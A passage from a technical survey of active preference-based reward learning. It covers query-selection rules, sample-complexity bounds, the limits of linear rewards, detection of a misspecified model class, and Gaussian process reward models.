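- 1,024 single-candidate queries each test whether one particular reward is the right one, in a format that nobody can misread.

The best strategy asks the check query and then the ten digit queries, 11 in total. A greedy program that scores queries by what they reveal about the reward never finds this strategy. The check query reveals nothing about the reward on its own. Until the program has asked it, a digit query reveals nothing either, because the answer to a digit query is equally likely to be right or reversed. Only the single-candidate queries have a positive score, so the program asks them one by one and needs about 512 on average. In general, with n combinations of reward and misreading, the greedy rule can need n/(4·log₂n) times as many queries as the best strategy.

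The rule fails here because the mistakes have a common cause. It would succeed if the program also counted information about the misreading, since the check query and each digit query would then be worth a full bit. But counting all information can be just as wasteful. In another example by Golovin and colleagues, the program only has to determine whether one particular candidate out of n is the right one. One query is enough for that, while a rule for identifying the exact candidate may need n/2 queries.

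If the program knows how consistent the person is, Bradley-Terry answers are independent of each other once the reward is fixed. According to Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016), in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, greedily maximizing information gain is near-optimal under this kind of independence and can be arbitrarily bad without it. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) adds the condition that the noise must leave the possible outcomes sufficiently distinguishable. Otherwise, the greedy rule can fail to select informative tests.

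Real people can break the independence by favouring whichever option is on the left, being less consistent than the program assumes, or repeating the same mistake on similar pairs. Chen and colleagues designed a selection rule for such cases, with a guarantee for two-answer tests whose errors are independent. Their first attempt had the same flaw as volume removal. It gave a pure coin flip a score of 0.18 and a perfectly reliable test only 0.112, so they had to subtract the part of each score that came from noise alone.

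### Entropy pursuit

A much stronger result holds for linear rewards. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) proves that greedily reducing the entropy of the weights, called entropy pursuit, is exactly optimal over any number of queries, so planning ahead cannot reduce the entropy more.

The proof depends on assuming that the person has a definite favourite, determined by the weights, and that noise changes the answer with a fixed probability. If 5% of answers are wrong, a query gains H(answer) − 0.29 bits, where 0.29 is the entropy of an event with a 5% chance. The gain is largest, at 0.71 bits, when the program considers both answers equally likely. This maximum doesn't depend on earlier answers, so no strategy can gain more than 14.3 bits from 20 answers. A greedy program reaches that limit if it can always find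 a query that splits the posterior in half.

For a linear reward, some query always splits the posterior in half, provided that any feature difference ψ can be constructed. Take any plane through the origin and suppose 70% of the posterior lies on its positive side. Rotating the plane by 180 degrees swaps the two sides, so the share changes continuously from 70% to 30% and must pass through 50%. With a fixed pool of queries, the split will rarely be exact, but Pallone and colleagues show that small deviations lose little information. If 5% of answers are wrong, a 60:40 split still gains 0.69 bits.

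Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization*, prove something similar for any finite set of candidates, linear or not. Suppose there is always a test whose predicted probability lies within δ of one half, and noise flips each answer with probability α. Greedy information gain then needs on average at most

H(candidates) / (h(½ + δ) − h(α))

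tests, where h is the entropy of a two-way choice. For 10,000 equally likely candidates, δ = 0.2 and 5% errors, the bound is about 22. The older logarithmic factor would allow more than 130 even without noise. In two image datasets, the team found that a suitable test always existed with δ at 0.17 and 0.22. Whether a pool of comparisons contains such tests depends on the pool, but 500,000 pairs that differ in only four features probably do.

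Both results assume that the error rate is the same for every query, but under Bradley-Terry, people make more mistakes when the options are close. In the model of Pallone and colleagues, a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second for the household robot is as good a question as a choice between 2 and 8.

The difference grows as learning proceeds. Once the posterior is fairly narrow, the plane that halves it passes close to every plausible w, so the reward gap w·ψ is always small. When two candidates predict gaps of +0.1 and −0.1, the answer provides only 0.0018 bits, compared with 0.16 bits for gaps of +1 and −1. Narrowing the posterior tenfold makes each further answer about a hundred times less informative. A longer ψ would widen the gaps, but the machine's possible movements limit its length. The optimality of entropy pursuit therefore applies best early in learning, when questions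 with large reward gaps are still available.

### Counting bits

How many answers a class needs at the very least follows from its size. Since preferences only reveal the direction of w, a linear reward with d features has d − 1 unknowns. Learning each to precision ε means distinguishing about 1/ε values, or (1/ε)^(d−1) directions in all, and each answer provides at most one bit. The program therefore needs about

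(d − 1)·log₂(1/ε)

answers. For d = 4 and ε = 0.01 this is 3 × 6.64, or about 20. Ten features need about 60 answers and a hundred need about 660. Halving ε adds only d − 1 answers.

Random queries do much worse than well-chosen ones, even if the person never errs. With two features, the unknown is an angle. Ten well-chosen queries halve the circle ten times and leave an arc of 0.35 degrees. Ten random queries leave an arc of about 33 degrees on average, because most of the later queries do not split the remaining arc. The number of queries needed to reach precision ε grows with log(1/ε) if they are well chosen and with 1/ε if they are random.

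*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) proves an equally large gap for ranking n items. In general, n! orders are possible, and sorting 1,000 items takes at least about 8,500 comparisons. But if each item is a known point in d dimensions and the person prefers items closer to some unknown ideal point, only about n^(2d) orders are possible, so around 2d·log₂n bits are enough to specify one. For 1,000 items in four dimensions, that is about 80 bits. Linear rewards are a special case of this model.

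Their algorithm gets within a constant factor of this on average without computing any score. It adds the items one at a time in random order and queries a comparison only if the earlier answers don't already imply the result. As the region that could contain the ideal point shrinks, the earlier answers imply nearly all the results. Random selection would need at least 420,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs to have an even chance of finding the exact order of the same 1,000 items. Finding the exact order requires resolving every near-tie, however, and a robot that only has to behave well can ignore most of those. Although the algorithm needs few comparisons on average, some arrangements of items need at least n − 1 even in two dimensions.

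Answers are noisier when the two options are close in reward, and this removes much of the advantage. Take four features, a weight vector w of length 1 and feature differences no longer than 2. Under Bradley-Terry, estimating the direction of w with a standard error of 0.01 along each of its three unknowns takes about 30,000 answers, however well the program chooses the queries. For a person ten times as consistent, it takes about 300. Both numbers are far above the lower bound of 20 given by the bit count. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many answers but adds only ten to the bit count. This may be one reason why chosen queries cut the number of answers by about half in the simulations of Park and Collins, and not by a factor of a hundred. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving in those simulations, which suggests that users rarely need such precision.

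### The eluder dimension

For nonlinear reward classes, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how many queries are needed. Theorists often instead use the *eluder dimension*, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. It measures how long a sequence of inputs can be when a function's value at each input can't be accurately predicted from its values at the earlier ones.

A behaviour is *independent* of a list of earlier ones if two functions in the class nearly agree on the whole list but differ by more than ε on the new behaviour. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every behaviour is independent of those before it. (The full definition measures agreement by the root of the summed squared differences, and lets the threshold be any single value of at least ε.)

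If a class allows any rewards for five behaviours, knowing four of the rewards gives no information about the fifth, so the eluder dimension is 5. For a linear reward with two features, the values at (1, 0) and (0, 1) determine both weights exactly, and therefore every other reward. When agreement is only approximate, small errors in the weights can add up on a new behaviour, so the eluder dimension for d features is of the order of d·log(1/ε), similar to the bit count.

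A single bend in the function changes the picture completely. Neural networks commonly use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Consider rewards of the form

R(x) = max(0, w·x − ½)

where w and x both have length 1. This class has as many parameters as the linear one, but the reward is zero unless x lies within 60 degrees of w. Now choose a set of directions that are all at least 60 degrees apart and query them in turn. If w is one of these directions, every query gives zero until the program reaches w itself, where the reward is ½. Any two candidates that the program has not yet reached agree on all the earlier queries, so each query except possibly the last is independent of the ones before.

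Three dimensions have room for 12 such directions, eight have room for 240, and 24 have room for 196,560, so the eluder dimension is at least 11, 239 and 196,559 respectively. Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) proved that the eluder dimension of simple ReLU networks grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and Li, Kamath and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021).

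The eluder dimension enters query bounds because many algorithms ask a question only when the reward functions that still fit the data disagree about the answer. Each such question is a surprise in the sense of the definition, and the eluder dimension limits how many surprises there can be. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) analysed a learner that sees one situation after another, chooses between actions and may ask an expert which of two is better. Over T rounds, its number of queries is at most of the order of

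min(T, D²/Δ²)

where D is the eluder dimension and Δ is the smallest margin by which the expert prefers the best action to any other. In full reinforcement learning, where the effects of actions are also unknown, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) proved that the total loss from learning grows with the square root of the number of episodes. It is multiplied by a factor that depends on the eluder dimension of the preference model and of the model of the environment.

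D²/Δ² is a useful limit for a linear class with a clear margin. But for the ReLU class in 24 dimensions, D² alone is about 39 billion, so in practice the minimum is T and the theorem does not rule out a query in every round.

### Guarantees for language model feedback and neural networks

Two algorithms from the language model literature come with guarantees under Bradley-Terry noise. *Active Preference Optimization*, by Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), assumes that the reward is linear in known features of the prompt and response. It queries the prompt and pair of responses whose reward difference is most uncertain given the queries so far. With T answers, the reward that the final policy loses on its worst prompt shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving this loss takes four times as many answers. Das and colleagues also construct a problem in which choosing prompts at random leaves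 a constant loss, because it almost never reaches the prompts that matter.

The 1/√T rate is the same slow rate that Bradley-Terry noise imposes on precise estimates of w. Bounds of this kind usually also contain a factor for the flattest part of the Bradley-Terry curve, where answers are least informative. That factor is about 10 if no reward gap exceeds 2 and about 22,000 if gaps reach 10, so rescaling the rewards can change the guarantee by several orders of magnitude even with the same features.

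*Neural-ADB*, by Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), extends the approach to a neural network. It again guarantees that the worst loss falls towards zero as answers accumulate, but the bound contains a quantity called the *effective dimension* in place of the number of features.

A very wide network changes only slightly during training, so it behaves almost like a linear model. The features of a behaviour in this linear model are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each of its parameters. There may be millions of these features, but the effective dimension reflects how many different directions they vary in across the queries. It is roughly log det(I + c·K), where K is a matrix of the similarities between the queries' lists of derivatives and c is a constant. For example, if there are 100 queries, c is 1 and each query's list has length 1, the effective dimension is ln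 101, or 4.6, when all the lists point in the same direction. It is 100·ln 2, or 69, when they are all at right angles to each other.

In the first case, the effective dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers, and the guarantee is nearly as good as for a linear reward with few features. In the second, the effective dimension grows as fast as the number of answers, and the bound never becomes small. Which case applies depends on the data, and developers could estimate it from K before collecting many answers. The theory also assumes networks far wider than anyone would train for this purpose. Networks are often used because they learn new features during training, but a network that does so behaves less like the linear model in the proof.

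### Why a larger class need not cost more

A large upper bound for networks shows only that the proof could not guarantee anything better, so these results don't establish that a network needs thousands of answers while a linear reward needs 20. In the ReLU class, for example, a learner that could observe rewards directly would find a nonzero one by querying random directions, which takes about 180 tries on average in 24 dimensions. That is many more than a linear reward needs, but only a thousandth of the eluder dimension. The difficulty also arises only for people who are indifferent to almost everything, and most human preferences give a learner more information.

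Counting parameters is also misleading, because many parameter settings represent the same function. Applying the bit count to the 4,096 connections between the two hidden layers used by Zhou and Biyik would give about 27,000 answers. But reordering the 64 units of a hidden layer, together with their connections, doesn't change the output, so a program learning a reward doesn't need to find out which of the 64! (about 10⁸⁹) orderings it has.

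The starting distribution matters more than either count. The bound of Chattopadhyay and colleagues depends on the entropy of the distribution over candidates, not on the number of candidates. If a class consists of 16 simple rewards and a million complicated ones, all equally likely, the entropy is 19.9 bits. If the simple ones share 99% of the probability, the entropy is 4.2 bits, although the class is just as expressive. With a suitable set of queries, the average number of answers needed falls in about the same proportion.

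But the program needs more evidence for the unusual person who has one of the complicated rewards. That reward starts with a probability of one in 100 million, so singling it out takes 26.6 bits of evidence, compared with 19.9 under equal probabilities. If the program used only the 16 simple rewards, it would never find that person's reward.

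## What a linear reward cannot express

A linear reward cannot express some ordinary preferences, such as liking a middle value best. Suppose the only feature, x, is the speed at which a robot hands over a cup, ranging from 0 to 1, and the person likes 0.5 best. The linear reward is R(x) = w·x. With a positive weight the best speed is 1, with a negative weight it is 0, and with a weight of zero all speeds are equally good, so no weight makes 0.5 the single best speed.

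The same is true with more features. If behaviour C has feature values halfway between those of A and B, its linear reward is also halfway between theirs, so C cannot beat both. Unless all the weights are zero, the best behaviour lies at the edge of the feasible region, the set of feature values the machine can produce. If the features can vary independently, the region is a box and the best behaviour is at a corner, with every feature that has a nonzero weight at its minimum or maximum.

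A linear reward can favor a compromise between two features when the set of possible combinations has a curved edge. Suppose a car can go faster only by giving up clearance, and the possible combinations of speed s and clearance c fill a quarter of a disc, s² + c² ≤ 1. With weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.8 on clearance, the reward is highest at a speed of 0.6 and a clearance of 0.8, which is still on the edge. This is one way a linear reward can produce sensible driving. However, it can't express a preference for moderate speed when the car could go faster without giving up anything else.

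### Adding squares and products

Adding x² as a second feature solves the problem with the cup. With weights of 1 and −1 the reward becomes

R(x) = x − x² = 0.25 − (x − 0.5)²

which peaks at 0.5. Weights of 2c and −1 put the peak at any other value c. The reward is still a weighted sum, so the posterior is still log-concave and the program can sample it as before. The possible behaviours now lie on the curve (x, x²) instead of a straight line, and every point on that curve is an edge.

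Designers often build the peak into the feature instead. The driving simulation in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) uses the speed feature −(v − 1)², where v is the car's speed. This feature peaks at a speed of 1 for everyone, and its weight only determines how much a driver minds other speeds. If v and v² were separate features, the program could learn each driver's favourite speed, but it would have to learn one more weight.

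A designer who doesn't know which features have a peak or which ones interact has to add every square and every product of two features to the linear terms. With d features, that makes d(d + 3)/2 terms in total. The table also gives the minimum number of answers for a precision of 0.01, calculated from the earlier bit count.

| Features | Weights in a linear reward | Weights with all terms up to degree two | Minimum answers, linear | Minimum answers, degree two |
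|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 27 |
| 10 | 10 | 65 | 60 | 425 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,150 | 660 | 34,200 |

A prior that puts most of the extra weights close to zero would reduce these numbers. But a reward function with all the degree-two terms can still have only one peak. If someone likes two mini-golf targets and dislikes the one between them, the reward function needs higher-degree terms, and with ten features there are 285 terms up to degree three.

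### The mini-golf study

Bıyık and colleagues tested a linear reward on this task with ten people aged 19 to 28. Each person gave the eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. A Fetch robot, which had no information about the scores or the target positions, then showed them pairs of shots. The only features were the shot's speed and angle.

Each participant answered 50 questions in shuffled order. Fifteen were selected by information gain under a linear reward, and another 15 by information gain under a nonlinear reward (a Gaussian process). Another 15 were random and were used to train a second copy of the nonlinear model. The remaining five, also random, were a test set for all three models. After the questions, the robot played the best shot according to each model, and the participant rated each shot from 1 to 9. The table gives averages with standard errors.

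| Reward class | Training queries | Prediction accuracy | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Chosen | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |
| Nonlinear | Random | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Nonlinear | Chosen | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |

Even with chosen queries, the linear model predicted no better than the nonlinear model did with random ones, and people rated its final shot 1.7 points lower. Its accuracy may have suffered less than its rating because knowing only that someone generally prefers harder shots or shots to the left often helps predict their choice between two random shots. The final shot, however, depends on where the reward is highest, which for a linear reward is always near a corner of the range of speeds and angles. The linear model did well only when someone's favourite target was near the edge.

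Using a linear model also affected which questions people were asked. Bıyık and colleagues note that the model explored only the boundaries of the range, so people saw few of the shots that would have revealed a preference for the middle.

Within the nonlinear class, choosing the queries added 0.12 to the accuracy and 1.8 points to the rating. The study had no linear model trained on random queries, so it can't show how much query choice helped the linear class, or whether expressiveness and query choice each account for about half of the rating's improvement from 3.4 to 6.9. The team reports statistical significance only for the best method's advantage over the other two. The accuracies are based on only 50 test answers in total, of which the models predicted 31, 31 and 37 correctly.

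The task was also designed so that a linear reward would fail, with targets in the middle of the range and two raw control inputs as features. The linear model would have had a much better chance if its features had been the distances to the eight targets, but it would then have had to learn eight weights from the same 15 answers.

### A missing feature, an interaction or a threshold

A liking for moderate values is not the only preference that a linear reward cannot express. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer et al., 2024) discusses others, using the example of people who decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. The features might be each patient's age, number of dependents and years on the waiting list.

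The person may care about something the program does not measure, such as a patient's past criminal behaviour. They can then give opposite answers for two pairs of patients whose measured features are identical. If the unmeasured feature is correlated with a measured one, the measured feature's weight absorbs part of the unmeasured feature's effect, and the model predicts well until the correlation changes.

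Features can also interact. Someone may give more weight to dependents when the patient is young. A linear reward adds the same amount for three dependents whether the patient is 30 or 70, and no choice of weights changes that. Adding the product of age and number of dependents as a feature would fix this case. In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), the philosopher Shelly Kagan criticised the same additive assumption in moral theory, arguing that the importance of one consideration can depend on the others.

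A *threshold* is harder to accommodate. Suppose someone cares only whether a patient is under or over 50. For this person, the difference between 49 and 51 is large and the difference between 51 and 80 is zero. A linear reward makes the second difference 14.5 times as large as the first. Adding squares and products of features can only approximate a sudden step. A feature that is 1 above age 50 and 0 below it would match this person's preferences exactly, but the designer would need to know that the threshold is at 50.

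### How chosen queries can hide the error

Suppose a program models the same person, who likes a handover speed of 0.5, with the reward w·x, where w can be anything from −2 to 2. Information gain favours large feature differences, so the program selects a comparison between 0 and 1. The person dislikes both equally and picks one at random. A weight of zero predicts this behaviour, so the posterior narrows around zero. Its standard deviation is about 0.2 after 100 answers and about 0.1 after 400. The program therefore treats the person as almost certainly indifferent to speed. It also keeps selecting the same comparison, because 0 and 1 are still the furthest apart. If it then has to choose a speed, any small weight left over from chance will make it choose 0 or 1, the two speeds the person likes least.

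Comparing 0.5 with 0 and 0.5 with 1 would have exposed the mistake, because this person prefers 0.5 in both cases. If they answer each question ten times and always choose 0.5, no value of w gives those 20 answers a probability above one in a million. But the program doesn't choose these questions, because under its class of linear rewards they are less informative than comparing 0 with 1.

If the person's favourite speed is 0.7, the posterior concentrates on a different wrong answer. The person now chooses 1 over 0, so every repetition raises the probability that the program assigns to w being positive. The program recommends a speed of 1, although the person would prefer any speed between 0.4 and 1.

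As answers accumulate, the posterior generally settles on the weights that best fit the queries the program has asked. If the class contains the person's reward, these are the right weights for any informative set of queries. If it doesn't, different queries lead to different weights, and the weights that best fit the most informative queries may fit badly on the behaviours the robot must later choose between. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that the program uses the class both to choose queries and to learn from the answers, so a wrong class can do damage at both steps.

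In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) tested how a wrong model of people's choices affects query selection. They simulated people who accepted or refused gambles, drawn from a set of 200, each with one possible gain and one possible loss. The program assumed expected utility theory, in which a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. When the simulated people followed that theory, choosing queries by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them at random, and both methods ended up equally accurate. The team then simulated people who followed cumulative prospect theory, in which people can distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Over 1,000 simulations of 100 queries each, choosing queries by information gain led to consistently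 worse predictions than choosing them at random.

Fitting a straight line to data from a quadratic curve gave the same result, and the penalty for choosing queries generally grew with the mismatch between the model class and the truth. Sloman and colleagues found that assuming more noise helps. In the straight-line experiment, increasing the assumed standard deviation tenfold almost eliminated the penalty. Nearly all of the benefit remained when the team kept the original queries, so it came from the model's less confident predictions. But each answer then moves the posterior less, which loses some of the savings from choosing queries.

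Tang and colleagues split the squared error of the learned model into three parts:

(best − truth)² + (learned − best)² + 2·(best − truth)·(learned − best)

Here "best" means the closest match in the class, and each part is an average over the cases in which people will use the model. More answers can't reduce the first part. The third depends on whether the other two errors have the same sign. If the best linear reward is 0.2 too high for some behaviour, the final error is 0.1 when the learned reward is 0.1 below the best one, and 0.3 when it is 0.1 above.

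Their selection rule multiplies information gain by two factors. The first favours queries that resemble the cases in which people will use the model, and the second favours queries where the two errors are likely to cancel out. When they fitted a straight line to quadratic data, information gain with only the first factor beat both plain information gain and random selection, and using both factors was better still. The full rule also did best at locating the source of a signal and at choosing when to take blood samples, although its queries were the least representative, so resemblance to later use does not fully determine how well a rule performs. The gains may be smaller in reward learning, because all three tasks use numerical measurements, which carry much more information than comparisons.

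### Simulated moral choices

Keswani and colleagues compared chosen queries with random ones for all three kinds of mismatch. They simulated 50 people per setting, asked each one between 5 and 50 questions, and tested the learned weights on 1,000 new comparisons. The learned reward was always linear. One method chose the question whose answer was most uncertain under the current model, and the other used information gain. When the simulated people had linear rewards, both methods beat random querying in every setting.

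The team produced thresholds by giving people small decision trees, which use a few if-then rules to assign a value to a patient. With few features, both selection methods did about as well as random querying or worse. With many features, information gain was slightly ahead after 30 questions.

When the number of interacting feature pairs was much smaller than the number of features, both methods still beat random querying after 30 questions. Accuracy fell as the team added more interactions. Hiding features from the program also lowered accuracy, and the advantage of choosing queries over asking random ones shrank as more features were hidden.

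Keswani and colleagues found milder effects than Sloman and colleagues did. When the model class was badly wrong, choosing queries lost most of its advantage over random querying but seldom did much worse. The measure of success may explain part of the difference. Keswani and colleagues counted correct predictions, so a wrong prediction made with 99% confidence was scored the same as one made with 51%. Sloman and colleagues used a score that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and a narrow posterior around the wrong weights produces overconfident predictions. A wrong model class might therefore do less harm to a robot that only has to pick the better of two options than to one that uses its confidence to decide when to stop asking questions.

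### Detecting a wrong class

The simplest check is to hold out the answers to some random queries from training and see how many the model predicts correctly. The queries should compare behaviours that the robot will have to choose between. They also have to be chosen independently of the selection rule, because the rule may leave out the questions that would expose the error, as it did with the handover speeds.

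This check requires many answers. With 50 test answers and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is still almost 6 percentage points, and the program may have needed fewer than 50 answers for training. To save answers, the program can make every fifth query random, record the model's prediction before the person answers, and then train on the answer as usual, so that each random query provides both test and training data. Sloman and colleagues also recommend mixing in exploratory queries to protect against a biased selection.

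An accuracy of 80% may mean that the model class is wrong or that the person is inconsistent. Repeating a few questions helps distinguish the two. Keswani and colleagues cite a kidney allocation study in which participants departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time on certain repeated comparisons. If someone does this 15% of the time, no model can be expected to predict more than 85% of their answers, so 80% is close to the limit. If someone never changes their answer, 80% suggests that the model class can't capture part of how they choose.

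*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) shows how to detect a wrong class of reward functions from richer kinds of feedback. The method assumes that the probability of a demonstration is proportional to exp(−β·cost), where the cost is a weighted sum of features and the weights have a fixed length. If β is zero, the person moves at random, and if it is large, they are close to perfect. Most methods fix β in advance, but this one learns it together with the weights. If even the best weights need a low β to explain what the person did, the robot can ignore the input or ask for clarification.

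Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features measured movement efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance that no feature measured, β was low for all weights.

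The method failed when the person started in a different position, because some of the paths that avoided their body then also avoided the laptop. From those paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. A feature in the reward model can therefore hide the absence of a correlated one, and only demonstrations in which the two features vary separately will reveal the error.

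Another twelve people corrected the robot by pushing the arm while it moved. With a fixed β, the robot treats every push as evidence about the features it knows. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of a person who pushes the robot to keep it further away from her. If the robot knows only about its distance to the table, it could change the weight on that distance instead. In the twelve-person study, learning β significantly reduced this kind of error when the robot lacked the relevant feature, and made no significant difference when it had the feature. Participants noticed less unwanted learning but did not rate the robot as significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted, which makes sense because a robot that ignores a push still hasn't learned what the person meant by it.

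Comparisons are harder to check in this way. A demonstration is a choice among thousands of paths, so a single one can look very unlikely under every set of weights. A single comparison has only two answers, and some weights will explain either one unless the two behaviours have identical features, so the problem can only show up across many answers. In a linear reward learned from comparisons, the length of w acts as β, so a w that shrinks towards zero suggests that the person is either inconsistent or has preferences that no reward in the class can express.

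These checks are still needed with a more expressive class. Bobu and colleagues warn that such a class makes a mismatch harder to spot, because a flexible reward can explain almost any single input, and it may take a lot of feedback to show that no reward in the class fits all of it.

### The case for a linear reward

The main argument for linear rewards is that they can be learned from few answers, and when the person's reward is linear, the extra flexibility of a larger class isn't needed. In simulations with linear true rewards, Bıyık and colleagues found that a linear model learned faster than their nonlinear one. The nonlinear model caught up in the tasks with a car (four features) and a tossing robot (two features), but it was still behind after 200 queries in the task with a swimming robot (ten features).

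A linear reward can also be good enough when it is not exactly right. If someone's favourite speed is 1.2 and the robot can only reach 1, their true reward rises over the robot's whole range, so a linear reward with a positive weight on speed puts every pair of speeds in the right order.

Katz and colleagues studied 15 human drivers, who each answered 100 chosen queries and then 75 test queries. The team compared a linear reward on four hand-made features with a version that added one feature learned by a neural network. The added feature raised accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the drivers. The gains were small for drivers whose answers the original features already predicted well, and the one driver who did not benefit had the highest accuracy to begin with. The four features were therefore nearly sufficient for some drivers but clearly insufficient for others, and the designer could not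 have known in advance which drivers would need the extra feature.

Linear weights are also easy to interpret. An engineer who sees a weight of zero on clearance can tell at once that the car will not keep its distance, whereas a network with thousands of parameters can't be read this way. But the weights describe the person only if a linear reward can represent their preferences. In the handover example, an engineer would take the weight of zero to mean that the person is indifferent to speed, when they actually have a favourite speed. Sloman and colleagues raise the same concern about psychological tests, where a biased estimate of someone's impulsivity could lead to the wrong treatment.

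A designer can keep most of these advantages by starting with a linear reward and extending it only where it fails. Sloman and colleagues suggest alternating between a flexible model and a simple one, using the flexible model's results to find what the simple one lacks. By the bit count, adding one squared term for a feature with a suspected peak raises the minimum number of answers by about seven, while adding every square and product for ten features raises it by about 365.

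## Gaussian process rewards

A designer who extends a linear reward has to guess which squares, products or thresholds to add. With a *Gaussian process*, the designer only specifies how quickly the reward can change between behaviours, and the answers to queries determine the reward's shape. The program can still compute its uncertainty about every behaviour, which it needs to choose queries. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) describes Gaussian processes as the standard model for tuning a system through comparisons alone.

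### Similar behaviours, similar rewards

A Gaussian process has no weights. It treats the rewards of any list of behaviours as jointly normal random variables. Before any answers, each reward has a mean of zero, and a function called the *kernel* gives the covariance between any two. Bıyık and colleagues start from the most common kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−θ·‖x − y‖²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the feature values of two behaviours, and θ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. For the robot that hands over a cup at a speed between 0 and 1, with θ = 4, speeds of 0.5 and 0.6 have a covariance of 0.96, so their rewards are almost certainly close. The covariance is 0.37 for speeds of 0 and 0.5, and only 0.02 for speeds of 0 and 1, so knowing the reward at one end of the range gives almost no information about the reward at the other.

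If the reward at speed 0.5 were known to be 1, the program could predict the reward at any other speed. The predicted mean is the covariance between the rewards at the two speeds, and the variance is 1 minus the square of that covariance. At speed 0.6 the mean is 0.96 and the variance 0.08. At speed 1 the mean falls to 0.37 and the variance rises to 0.86, close to its starting value of 1. Uncertainty therefore grows with distance from the behaviours the program has information about.

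### Fixing the zero point

Comparisons leave the zero point of the reward open, so Bıyık and colleagues set the reward of one arbitrary behaviour p to zero. They change the kernel to match:

k(x, y) − k(x, p)·k(p, y)

This is the covariance that remains once the program knows the reward at p. The variance at p itself is zero.

The choice of p doesn't rule out any preferences, but it slightly affects the starting distribution. With p at speed 0, the variance of the reward gap between speeds 0 and 1 is 1.00, compared with 1.96 under the original kernel. The starting distribution therefore favours smaller gaps between p and other behaviours, and it takes some answers to correct this.

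The scale of the reward is also ambiguous. Wu and Gardner (2026) point out in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* that doubling both the rewards and the noise leaves all the answer probabilities the same. The designer can therefore fix either the reward scale or the noise and adjust the other.

### Updating on comparisons

If people could report rewards as numbers with normally distributed errors, the posterior would be another Gaussian process with an exact formula. A comparison instead multiplies the prior by the S-shaped probit factor Φ((R(A) − R(B)) / (√2·σ)). The resulting posterior is skewed, and after many comparisons nobody can compute its mean and variance exactly.

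The usual remedy is the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the lopsided distribution with a normal one in two steps:

1. Find the most probable rewards for all the behaviours that have appeared in queries, and use them as the new mean.
2. Measure how sharply the log-probability curves downwards at that point, and use the curvature to set the new variances and covariances. A sharper peak means less uncertainty.

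The first step is reliable because the log posterior is concave in these rewards, as it is in the weights of a linear reward, and so has only one peak. The kernel then extends the result to behaviours the person has never seen.

Suppose the person in the cup example prefers 0.5 to 0 and also prefers 0.5 to 1. With σ = 1 and the reward fixed at zero for speed 0, the approximation gives estimated rewards of 0.54 at speed 0.5 and −0.10 at speed 1. These two answers are enough to produce an estimated reward that peaks at a speed of about 0.48, a preference for the middle that no linear reward in speed can represent.

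The quality of the approximation depends on how consistently the person answers. Suppose two behaviours, A and B, have independent rewards, each with a variance of 1, and the person picks A. Wu and Gardner derive an exact formula for the mean after one further answer, and the exact variance is also easy to compute in this case.

| Noise σ | Mean gap, exact | Mean gap, Laplace | Variance, exact | Variance, Laplace |
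|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.36 | 1.32 |
| 0.1 | 1.12 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

The Laplace approximation nearly matches the exact posterior when a person's answers are noisy. If the person is very consistent, preferring one option to another rules out all negative values for the reward gap between them. The most probable gap is then just above zero, while the average is much higher, so the Laplace approximation underestimates both the gap and the uncertainty about it.

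Bıyık and colleagues mention *expectation propagation*, which fits a normal distribution to each answer's factor in turn, as a more accurate but slower alternative to the Laplace approximation. *DT-PBO* (2025) lists another option, sampling from the exact skewed posterior. The Laplace approximation remains common because it is fast. For example, *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) uses it with the same probit model to learn how individual passengers want a car to drive.

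Menn and colleagues also note that when a program learns from numerical measurements, its remaining uncertainty depends only on which behaviours it measured, so it can calculate that uncertainty in advance. When it learns from comparisons, the uncertainty also depends on the answers. To predict its uncertainty after a query, the program therefore has to calculate it for both possible answers and weight the results by their probabilities.

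### Information gain without sampling

With a linear reward, a program can draw 1,000 weight vectors once and use them to score every pair. With a Gaussian process, it would have to sample rewards for each trajectory separately. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, avoid this with a formula that needs only the predicted means μ₁ and μ₂ of the two behaviours and the variance g of the difference between their rewards:

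information gain = h(Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(2σ² + g))) − m

m = √(c / (c + 2g)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (c + 2g)), with c = π·ln 2·σ²

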